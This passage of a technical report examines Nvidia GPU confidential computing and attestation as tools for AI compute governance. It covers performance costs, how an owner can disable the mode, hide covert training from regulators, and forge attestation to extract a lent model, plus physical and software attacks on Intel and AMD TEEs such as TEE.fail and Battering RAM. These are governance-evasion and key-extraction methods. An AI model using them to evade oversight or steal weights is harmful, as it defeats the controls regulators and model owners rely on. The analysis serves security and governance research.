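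Nvidia can also suspend a certificate with the status "CERT_HOLD", which adds a warning to the attestation result. Under the general standard for certificates, the issuer can lift a hold, so a hold could suit a dispute that is still under investigation.

Revoking the certificate for a product model should make all GPUs under it fail attestation at once, because every certificate in the chain has to be valid. Nvidia can also revoke the certificate behind a file of reference values. Users of that driver or board firmware should then switch to another version, according to the troubleshooting guide. These certificates also expire, and those in Intel's sample do so in October and December 2027. Owners who need to pass attestation can therefore come under pressure to update, even though secure boot would let them stay on old firmware for years.

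Nvidia makes all these decisions. The five keyholders could keep their own list of GPUs to which they will not release keys, without Nvidia's permission. Replacing Nvidia's certificates would be harder, because only Nvidia was present when each key went into its chip.

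## How confidential computing works on Nvidia GPUs

Once attestation has shown that a rented GPU is genuine, confidential computing hides the tenant's data from the operator while the GPU processes it. On the H100, keyholders might have to require this mode just to get attestation reports. It therefore matters how well the mode works, how many GPUs it can cover and how much it slows them down.

### A tensor's journey to the GPU and back

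AI software stores data and model weights in tensors, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a tenant sends a GPU a tensor with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 134 MB at two bytes per number. The tensor starts in the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this memory with a key the operator does not have. The GPU cannot read this memory, and its arithmetic units cannot work on encrypted numbers. The tensor must therefore cross from one protected area to another over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, where an operator with the right equipment could record it.

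The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU need shared keys before any data moves between them. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft, described how this is set up in their talk *Hopper Confidential Computing*. The host turns on confidential mode in the GPU's stored settings and resets the GPU. The firmware erases the GPU's memory, sets up a firewall and only then opens the PCIe connection. The driver and the GPU then perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a connection that others can read.

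The driver and the GPU derive all their other keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of them on an H100:

- Six keys protect traffic with the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU. Two are for commands and replies, two for small memory transfers and two for reports of memory errors.
- Six keys protect traffic to SEC2, the security processor. Half of them encrypt data and half sign it. User programs, the operating system and the commands that erase GPU memory each have a pair.
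- The other 32 keys belong to the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU. There are eight engines, and each has separate keys for the two directions and for user programs and the operating system (8 × 2 × 2 = 32).

Separate keys mean that if an attacker copies a message from one channel into another, it will not decrypt. With the keys in place, the tensor can travel:

1. Nvidia's software in the virtual machine encrypts the tensor on the CPU. It uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, which also produces a tag, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data.
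2. The software writes the encrypted tensor to a *staging buffer*, an area of memory that the virtual machine shares with the outside. Nvidia calls it a bounce buffer. The operator can copy its contents but cannot decrypt them.
3. A copy engine fetches the encrypted tensor over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the tensor into the *compute protected region*, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
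4. The GPU's arithmetic units do their work on the plain numbers.
5. A copy engine encrypts the result with the key for the other direction and writes it to a staging buffer.
6. The software in the virtual machine checks the result and decrypts it into private memory.

The sender and receiver also count their messages, and the count changes how each one is encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this defeats an operator who records a message and resends it later, because the receiver's count has increased and the tag no longer matches. It also makes two copies of the same tensor look different in transit.

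A counter value must never repeat under the same encryption key, so Nvidia's software replaces the keys periodically. According to Nvidia's (2025) release notes, key replacement did not yet work on Blackwell GPUs or in the mode for eight Hopper GPUs. To get new keys in the eight-GPU mode, customers had to shut down and restart the virtual machine, which would interrupt a long training run.

When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU stays locked until the next reset. The firmware then erases the memory and the keys before another tenant can use the GPU.

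### Protected memory and the firewall

The H100 does not encrypt the tensor while it is in GPU memory. The memory is in the same package as the processor, and Nvidia's threat model for confidential computing excludes attacks that involve opening the package. The RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, has its memory chips outside the processor's package, and Nvidia encrypts the traffic between them and the processor.

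A firewall protects tensors in an H100's memory. When confidential mode is off, an administrator of the host can use address windows on PCIe to read and change the GPU's memory and to access its registers, small storage cells that hold settings and status information. In confidential mode, the firewall blocks this access to the whole protected region of memory and to most of the registers. Another firewall blocks access from other GPUs over NVLink.

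The GPU's arithmetic units cannot read or write outside the protected region, and a copy engine can take data out only in encrypted form. The GPU also turns off its performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing. The server's management controller, which technicians use to maintain the server remotely, gets little more than the GPU's health status.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall with a program that simulated a curious administrator by reading a 16 MB window of register addresses four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 addresses (7.94%) returned a nonzero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, and nearly all the others returned zero.

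The host needs access to some registers to manage the GPU, for example to reset it. But Nvidia does not publish what the 1,042 registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them gives useful information to an attacker. A zero can mean either that the firewall hides a register or that there is nothing at that address. Because the program only read addresses, the scan does not show which registers the host can still change.

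### What an operator can still observe

The same researchers looked for gaps in the encryption between the CPU and the GPU. Their server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but their system supported only one GPU per virtual machine. They traced six kinds of traffic.

The commands sent to the GSP leaked the most information. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the queue around it readable, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. An operator can find the queue by searching memory, because the table that lists the queue's pages begins with the table's own address. The operator can then see when the driver sends a command and can sometimes infer its type. By changing the pointers, the operator might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although forging a new command would require the key.

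An operator can also tell large memory transfers from small ones by timing them. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of a virtual machine, and transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. The driver signs the commands that erase GPU memory but does not encrypt them, so an operator can read them. The signals that report the end of an erasure have no protection, so an operator could tamper with them.

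The leaks exposed the pattern of activity but not the tensor itself, and signatures that the operator cannot forge limit the possible manipulation. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information too and making transfers of different sizes take the same time.

The security of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, is a larger uncertainty. CUDA handles most of a tenant's data, and its main components are closed source. Gu and colleagues saw it collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines but could not see how it used them, and they rated its security as unknown.

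In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB while a program copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the CPU. CUDA therefore seems to encrypt bulk data, at least in that direction. It is still unclear whether CUDA protects the queues that launch programs as well as it protects bulk data.

### What Nvidia has announced and what it has released

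Nvidia has often described a confidential mode well before customers could use it, and sometimes released something weaker. In the 2023 talk, Nvidia described H100s exchanging encrypted data over NVLink. The sending GPU would encrypt a tensor and write it to an unprotected part of the receiving GPU's memory, and the receiving GPU would decrypt it. Protected PCIe, the mode Nvidia later released for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, sends NVLink traffic unencrypted. Nvidia removed the encryption to improve performance.

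Protected PCIe gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. No other tenant shares these connections, but someone who tapped them could read the data. The mode works only in air-cooled servers with this configuration. Hopper's other confidential mode assigns a single GPU to each virtual machine.

According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that one virtual machine could use up to eight Blackwell GPUs with this protection. But in its release notes from the same month, Nvidia limited each virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU and called the limit temporary.

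Nvidia has since lifted this restriction. A customer in the forum thread reported that eight B200s worked with driver version 590. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a way of packaging software, list single-GPU and multi-GPU modes for the B200 as generally available. The newer B300 is not on that list, but Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* states that it also supports up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

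In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that they could divide a server with eight B300s into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs and run separate tenants at the same time. The multi-GPU mode of Nvidia's container software, by contrast, requires all the GPUs in a server to go to one virtual machine. Yin and Wang also found a gap in attestation, because the host still runs the software that divides up the NVLink network, and a tenant cannot verify that software or the routes it has set.

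Nvidia has also announced a direct encrypted path between CPU and GPU for Blackwell, based on two industry standards, TDISP and IDE. TDISP lets a virtual machine give a GPU access to its private memory after checking the GPU, and IDE has the PCIe hardware encrypt the data sent between them. Transfers would no longer need a staging buffer, which should make them much faster.

The CPU, GPU, firmware and driver must all support this path. Gu and colleagues note that with version 590 of the driver, Hopper and Blackwell still used only staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for the new path in February 2026, and Asad and Grunseid wrote in June that it was not yet shipping on their system.

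Nvidia has announced confidential computing for Vera Rubin that covers a whole rack, including Nvidia's own Vera CPUs and the NVLink connections. This would enlarge the protected unit from eight GPUs to 72. The *Release Notes* for confidential containers cover servers with Hopper and Blackwell GPUs but no rack of this kind.

### What the protection costs

Measured slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third. The table shows results from four companies that work on confidential computing: Nvidia, Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid), Phala (Yin and Wang), and Tinfoil (a 2026 blog post). "Serving" means running a finished model to answer users, and SGLang and vLLM are programs that do this.

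| Tested by | Hardware | Job | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 server | Serving Qwen3.5-397B with SGLang adapted to the mode | 1.0–7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) with adapted SGLang | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving Qwen3-8B with standard SGLang | 34–39% less output |
| Yin and Wang | B300 server | Serving several models with vLLM | 13–27% less output |
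| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 13% more time per step |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |
| Tinfoil | Blackwell GPUs | Training with Nvidia's NeMo software | 18–32% less output |

When Yin and Wang multiplied 8,192 by 8,192 matrices on a B300, confidential mode reduced the speed by only 0.2%, so the GPU's arithmetic does not explain the slowdown. At the measured speed, one multiplication with the 134 MB tensor takes about 0.7 milliseconds with the mode on or off.

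Confidential computing slows the transfer of the tensor to the GPU. Yin and Wang measured 55 GB a second with it off and 11 GB a second with it on, so the transfer would take 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4. This would hardly affect a program that loads the tensor once and multiplies it a thousand times, but a program that loads a new tensor for every multiplication would take about four times as long if it finished each transfer before starting the multiplication and each multiplication before starting the next transfer.

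The transfer is slow partly because the CPU has to encrypt everything in software. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core per GPU did this work at a time, and that adding threads did not help. Yin and Wang avoided this limit by opening several separate sessions with the GPU. This cut the time to load the model GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds, but existing programs have to be changed to use this method.

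Confidential mode adds a fixed delay to even tiny exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting a piece of work to a B200 took 3.5 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. When they served the small model Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM, the CPU submitted about 185 pieces of work per step, so the delays added up to 2.3 milliseconds per step, and output fell by a third. Bundling the work greatly reduces the delay. In an artificial test, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long when the CPU submitted each piece separately, but only 4% longer when it submitted them all as one recorded sequence.

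Confidential mode also prevents the CPU and GPU from working in parallel. Serving software usually copies finished text back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for each copy to finish. This explains the 34–39% loss with standard SGLang. When Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, the loss was typically around 1%. They measured this on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which spends longer on each step, so a fixed delay slows it by a smaller percentage.

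These causes explain much of the disagreement in the table. Nvidia tested software with fixes for confidential mode, while Yin and Wang started from vLLM's default settings. In one test, they recovered 57% of the loss by changing one setting. Most of their results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

They also found that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 but about 26% on the much faster B300. The delays are fixed while the computation gets shorter, so future GPUs could lose a larger share unless Nvidia also speeds up the connection.

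Hopper has the same weakness. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of serving models on Hopper GPUs. One identified transfers between CPU and GPU as an important source of delay. In the other, confidential mode slowed swapping between models, which consists almost entirely of transfers.

Encryption slows training further when it runs on several GPUs, because they constantly combine their results over NVLink. On four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of a common operation of this kind from 185 to 156 GB a second, and very small messages took about four times as long. Asad and Grunseid put the overall performance loss in training at 10–13%, but this excludes their 8-bit run, which lost nearly twice as much. Tinfoil's higher range therefore seems plausible, and the lower range is probably too optimistic for developers who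 train with 8-bit numbers.

### Can a large cluster train in this mode?

Confidential mode currently covers at most one server with eight GPUs. The company with 1,024 H100s would need at least 128 confidential virtual machines, each with its own keys and attestation. Its training software would have to connect them and encrypt the data they exchange.

Large clusters normally rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with both of Hopper's confidential modes, and Asad and Grunseid found it blocked on the B200 too. Data sent between GPUs in different servers therefore has to pass through a staging buffer and a CPU in each server.

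How much this would slow training is uncertain. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, and Yin and Wang left them for later work. For a rough estimate, suppose 128 servers train the 41-billion-parameter model in the table, each holding a full copy split across eight GPUs, and combine their corrections to the model after every step. With 16-bit corrections, each GPU would send about 20 GB and receive about 20 GB per step. At 50 GB a second, the speed of a 400-gigabit network link, this would take 0.4 seconds. At the 10 GB a second that Asad and Grunseid measured between a B200 and its CPU, it would take at least 2 seconds, and perhaps 4 if sending and receiving cannot overlap.

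A step of this model took about 14 seconds on one server without protection. The network would therefore add perhaps 10–25% to the step time, on top of the 13% for encryption within each server. A developer could tolerate that, but encrypting the network traffic would add more. The slowdown would probably be far greater for models so large that servers must exchange data during a step, not just at the end.

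Large-scale training in confidential mode looks possible but slow, and neither Nvidia's release notes nor these benchmarks cover it. If the five keyholders required the mode on the 1,024 H100s, the company could fairly object that nobody had shown how it would affect its training runs.

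## Whom confidential computing protects

Even if the slowdown proved acceptable, confidential mode would do little to restrain the company with the 1,024 H100s, which is its own tenant.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential audits of AI models, describes how an operator could cheat a tenant by reading the tenant's data, or by running a different program from the one the tenant requested and sending back false results. With confidential computing, the operator would have to collude with the chip maker to do either. A tenant that thinks collusion unlikely can rent from a company it does not otherwise trust.

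Regulators may also distrust the operator, but over undeclared work rather than data theft. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers what an inspector can learn from a power meter when the operator chooses the jobs, number formats and clock speeds, and may run jobs it has not declared. The inspector wants to know what the operator is running, and confidential mode helps to hide it.

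### Who trusts whom

The table draws on Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* and on the kinds of attacker listed in the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

| Party | Trust | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The protected party | Run any program in its virtual machine, including a badly written one that leaks its data |
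| Operator | Distrusted with data, trusted to keep the service running | Set the GPU's mode, cut the power or network, refuse to start a virtual machine |
| Other tenants on the server | Distrusted | Look for leaks through shared hardware |
| Someone with physical access | Distrusted, but the protection covers only simple attacks, such as recording PCIe traffic | Open the chip's package or attack it with laboratory equipment |
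| Model provider, if not the tenant | Trusted to supply honest software, but not given the users' data | Supply malicious or faulty software |
| Nvidia and the CPU maker | Trusted completely | Sign firmware with a back door |
| Key-release service | Trusted to check attestation reports | Send a key to the wrong machine, or to nobody |
| Regulator or other outsider | No role | Check an attestation report if someone provides one |

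The table has no separate row for the chip's owner. An owner that runs its own servers has the operator's powers, and if it also runs its own jobs, it is the protected party too.

Tenants rely on the operator for more than keeping the service running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes that cloud companies must also guard the hardware against physical attack. According to ANSSI, these companies often also supply part of the software inside the tenant's virtual machine, such as the firmware that starts it, and the tenant often cannot inspect this software.

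ANSSI therefore advises against relying on confidential computing when the cloud company may be hostile. It recommends moving to a trusted provider, or to dedicated hardware in a controlled building. The advice mainly concerns CPUs, but it also matters for GPUs, because the GPU's confidential mode depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Keyholders could not follow this advice, because the machines they want to control are in the cloud company's building.

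### Why the owner remains free

The server's administrator sets confidential mode, either with a privileged command from the host or through the server's management controller. A tenant inside a virtual machine cannot change it. Nertney's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (2023) lists three settings: on, off and "devtools", which keeps the encryption but gives developers access to the performance counters. Nertney describes running with the mode off as standard for the H100.

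Many clusters run on Kubernetes, a program for managing large numbers of servers. Nvidia's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* describes an option in its Kubernetes software that sets the default confidential computing mode for a whole cluster. It is initially "on", but the administrator can change it or override it on a single server with a label. If the company used this software, it could turn the mode off on all 128 of its servers without asking Nvidia or any keyholder. A cloud customer would notice when attestation failed, but the keyholders would notice only if they kept requesting attestation reports.

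The company would gain speed by disabling confidential mode, and it would regain the fast path between servers that the mode blocks. Confidential mode therefore doesn't work as a restriction, which has to make a GPU slower or useless for anyone who disables it.

Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so the operator can interrupt a job at any time. This does not expose the tenant's secrets, but it frees the GPU for another job. The keyholders want to stop a machine that its operator wants to keep running, but confidential mode gives outsiders no way to stop it.

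The mode also does not check what a job is for. Attestation can show that a virtual machine runs approved software, but in Nvidia's design the model provider approves that software. Nvidia acknowledges that the mode does not protect against a malicious software image from that provider or against flaws in the approved program. The company in the 1,024-GPU case would approve its own training software and register the values it is checked against, so a forbidden run would pass the checks as easily as a permitted one.

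Confidential mode can even make oversight harder. Suppose the company rents its GPUs from a cloud provider that has promised a regulator to report large training runs. Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists what the provider can measure from the host, including the load on CPUs and network cards and the health and mode of each GPU. Other measurements, including GPU utilization, come from inside the virtual machine, where whoever built the software decides what it reports.

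The cloud company would still know how many GPUs the customer rents and for how long. It would probably notice 1,024 of them working together for three months, but it might not be able to tell whether they were training a model or serving one. A power meter would provide only limited help. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the inspector can see total power but not how much each operation uses or how the work divides between declared and covert jobs.

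People who work on AI governance disagree about how to weigh this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes some who want to ban private AI products and regard the lost privacy as a "freedom tax", and some who dismiss TEEs as too flawed for an international treaty.

But secrecy can also make an inspection acceptable to a developer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a regulator could test a model inside a TEE without seeing the model, while the operator could not see the tests and prepare for them. In a small pilot, the nonprofit OpenMined tried this on H100s with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, they tested an open-source model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, on a biology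 dataset that the institute hosted. This sort of inspection is useful when developers agree to it, but it does not reveal models they keep elsewhere.

### A model on loan

The GPU owner's position changes if it wants something that another party can withhold. For example, when a developer protects a model through key release, the owner becomes the distrusted operator in the table, at least for that model.

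The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, built a demonstration of this with Mithril Security, a startup that works with secure hardware. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a "custodian" that has a powerful model and a "borrower" that wants to run it on the borrower's own premises. The custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights, and it wants to know how much the borrower uses the model and to be able to shut the model off.

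Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes how the system works:

1. The custodian ships the borrower a server with an Intel Xeon processor. The processor supports SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program, called an enclave, and not a whole virtual machine. The server has no model on it yet.
2. When the server starts, the enclave contacts the custodian's own server. Attestation shows the custodian that the enclave runs the right code and that the processor isolates its memory.
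3. The two sides agree on a key, and the custodian sends the encrypted model. Only the enclave can decrypt it.
4. Before each answer, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has some of its budget of queries left.
5. When the budget runs out, the enclave refuses further queries until the custodian grants more.

The demonstration used COVIDNet, a model for detecting signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In it, a user reached the query limit, and then a custodian cut off access.

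The custodian can cut off access by shutting down its own server, because the enclave stops answering when it gets no approvals. Unplugging the network cable doesn't help the borrower, since that also stops the approvals. A three-of-five rule needs this kind of refusal by default, and the custodian could presumably program its server to approve queries only after three of five keyholders had signed. The arrangement would have the same weakness as expiring licenses, because an honest borrower would lose the model whenever the connection or the custodian's server failed.

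The custodian had to trust Intel's processor to protect a secret from people who had the server in their own building. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures and that the system was not necessarily ready for use, partly because it ran on CPUs. Later assessments are also cautious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls research into tamper-proofing essential because people would have unsupervised physical access to TEEs used for governance. Ansari concludes that TEEs on AI accelerators need more research and development before governments could rely on them.

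The custodian also had to trust the program in the enclave. That program, not the processor, enforced the query limit, so a bug could have let the borrower bypass it. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, of the security company Quarkslab, had audited BlindAI, the software the demonstration was based on. Mithril no longer maintains BlindAI and has moved to a successor that supports GPUs.

Nvidia now publishes a design for developers of frontier models whose customers want to run the models on Nvidia GPUs in servers the customers control. The model arrives encrypted, and neither side sees the other's secrets. An ordinary online service, by contrast, sends the customer's data to the developer, while releasing open weights gives the customer the model.

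According to Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, attestation can fail if a GPU is not in the required confidential mode. A customer can still turn the mode off, but then cannot get the key to the model. If the operator changes a component that attestation measures, even to restore service in an emergency, Nvidia says to withhold the keys until someone has reviewed and approved the new measurement.

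In exchange for this protection, the developer gives up seeing the model's inputs and outputs, so it would not know if a customer asked the model for help with a cyberattack. To prevent such misuse, the developer would have to build filters into the software it ships with the model.

### What the owner can do without the loan

Suppose the company with 1,024 H100s borrows a model on these terms and runs it on one eight-GPU server. The terms restrict only those eight GPUs, and only while they run that model. The company can train a different model on the other 1,016 with confidential mode off. If the custodian ends the loan, the company can reset the eight GPUs and add them to the training run.

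The borrowed model could even help with that run, because the company can read the model's answers and collect them as training examples for its own model. A query budget limits how many answers it can collect, but a budget large enough for a business with many users might also provide enough examples for training.

Withholding the weights is more effective against a company that wants to train the borrowed model further. The company cannot start without the weights, and attested software could limit the amount of training and keep the new weights encrypted, so the keyholders would control later versions too. But the company has little reason to accept their terms once it can download or train a comparable model.

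If the company trains a model from scratch, the keyholders have no weights to withhold. Short of cutting off the building's electricity, their obvious remaining option is to stop the GPUs from computing. They could do that only if the chips had a mandatory check that the owner could not turn off.

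## Dependence on the host CPU and the attacks on it

Lending an encrypted model gives the lender some control over a GPU's owner, but only while the owner cannot get the decryption key. That key arrives in a confidential virtual machine on the server's Intel or AMD CPU. In 2025, researchers broke these CPUs' protection with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They had to open the server first, which the company with 1,024 H100s can do at any time.

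### What the GPU leaves to the CPU

Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The GPU's confidential mode requires a CPU that supports such virtual machines, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Nvidia also accepts plain SEV, an older AMD version, but recommends SEV-SNP because it protects memory against tampering.

The virtual machine holds the tenant's data before and after the GPU processes it, along with the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU. An operator who could read the virtual machine's memory could get the data without attacking the GPU, either by copying the 134 MB tensor before encryption or by taking the keys and decrypting recorded PCIe traffic. The virtual machine also configures the GPU and passes on the GPU's attestation report, so an operator who controlled the virtual machine could present a report from a different GPU.

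Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. Such a compromise also makes the GPU itself easier to attack. Researchers have found ways to spy on programs through a GPU's caches and to inject code into them, but the attacker typically needs direct access to the same GPU as the victim, which control of the virtual machine provides.

The GPU's secure boot and identity key do not depend on the CPU, so GPU 612 would still enforce a three-of-five rule in its own firmware even if the server's CPU were compromised. But the keyholders could no longer rely on software in the virtual machine, such as a program that counts training operations or one that erases a borrowed model's key at the end of a session.

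### How encrypted memory gives away its contents

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's data before it leaves the CPU for the memory modules. This encryption is *deterministic* (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the physical address, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times.

Suppose a program in a confidential virtual machine collects the five keyholders' votes on a training run and writes each one in turn to the same memory address. The CPU encrypts "yes" as 7F3A and "no" as C214 (real ciphertexts are longer). Someone recording the memory traffic sees 7F3A, 7F3A, C214, 7F3A, C214. They cannot decrypt the votes but can tell that the first, second and fourth were the same. If the company made the recording and cast the first vote, it can work out all five votes.

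Cryptographic keys can leak in the same way. A program that signs a message typically processes its private key a few bits at a time, and each group of bits has only a few possible values. An attacker can use repeated ciphertexts to tell which value the program used at each step.

An earlier version of Intel's SGX, made for PCs, avoided the problem by adding a value to the encryption that changed with every write. Intel dropped this on servers so that it could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Chuang, Seto and colleagues call the change a step back in *Poster: TEE.fail*.

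### Three attacks through the memory slots

The three attacks of 2025 all used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, had already used this idea to observe which addresses a protected program used. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but the 2025 attacks cost far less.

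| Attack | Memory type | Protection broken | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Read and changed memory that SGX protects |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Forged TDX attestation reports and extracted signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

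SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports the cost of WireTap. The cost of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM also interferes with it by making several addresses point to the same memory location, which lets the attacker access protected data.

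The same team had already broken AMD's protection in 2024 with BadRAM, which needed $10 of equipment, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel and AMD released software fixes for BadRAM, but Battering RAM bypasses them. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace. Inspectors who rely on evidence of tampering would have to seal the whole server, because a seal on the GPU alone would not reveal the attack.

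TEE.fail matters most for GPUs because it works on DDR5, the newer memory type. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the two earlier attacks applied only to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4, while TEE.fail extends to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. In SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the researchers explain that this exposed TDX and the latest SEV-SNP to attack, and with them Nvidia's GPU attestation.

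Chuang and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built their interposer from secondhand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, and modified the server's operating system. They observed a single signing operation and extracted from it the key that a Xeon uses to certify its attestation keys. The key let them sign a report for any fictitious TDX virtual machine. The server was fully up to date and had Intel's best attestation status.

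Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but an interposer can still read the ciphertext from the wires. Researchers used one to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine.

The researchers then tested services built on these TEEs, including Secret, a blockchain system that gives every participating server the same master key. They obtained that key by attacking a single server, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network. Keyholders can limit this risk by not giving many servers the same secret.

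The team also attacked dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs. They presented a genuine Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own. This let a programming notebook and a language model chat program pass Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection. The attack did not require a key from a GPU.

The trick worked because the GPU's report does not identify the CPU beside it. If the auditor lent the company an encrypted model, the company could combine a forged CPU report with a genuine GPU report from elsewhere. The auditor's key-release service would accept both signatures and send the key. The company could then decrypt the model on an ordinary server and keep a copy. Intel could revoke the Xeon's certificate once it learned of the theft, but the company would still have its copy.

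### Attacks by software

An operator can also attack a confidential virtual machine without opening the server. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and four of flaws in TDX, published between 2022 and 2026. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk describes CacheWarp (2023) as the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. Heckler and TDXdown, which affected TDX, followed in 2024. HyperTheft, also from 2024, is the most relevant to AI developers because it extracted model weights by exploiting patterns in ciphertext.

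*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) attacked SEV-SNP with a related method. It recovered passwords, cryptographic keys and operating system memory, and took over a user's web session.

In February 2025, Google reported that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside the CPU. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode without stealing AMD's signing key. A comparable mistake in Nvidia's secure boot would let an owner run firmware without the three-of-five rule.

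CPU makers can usually fix software flaws with new firmware or microcode, and a verifier can use attestation to check whether a machine has the fix. Keyholders could refuse to send keys to outdated machines, but they would still be exposed from the time an attacker finds a flaw until the fix is in place. Given the number of studies, such periods are likely to recur.

Two attacks described in 2026 target the connection between a user and a TEE. In one, according to Sakurai, an attacker diverts the connection to a different machine that runs the same software. In the other, CVE-2026-33697, the attacker relays attestation evidence between two connections and can read both. A design that puts only a nonce in the attestation report is vulnerable to this relay. The key-release exchange described earlier also puts the connection's public key in the report, so the attacker would first need the matching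 private key or the key that signs the reports. An attacker could get either key with an interposer.

The leaks that Gu and colleagues found in Nvidia's own protection in 2026 were milder, since they did not expose a tenant's data.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the physical attacks work. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy against attackers with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay. Intel had published these limits in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. It kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations.

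Nvidia's threat model inherits the CPU makers' assumptions, according to Gu and colleagues. As a result, confidential mode protects a tensor from someone who taps the connection between the CPU and GPU, but not from someone who taps the memory slots on the same board.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects the vendors' defense, objecting that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel did warn its customers four years earlier, but the operator that confidential computing is meant to keep out can always open its own servers. *Double Blind Evals* assumed that an operator would need the chip maker's help to cheat a tenant, but TEE.fail suggests that a soldering iron and some time may be enough.

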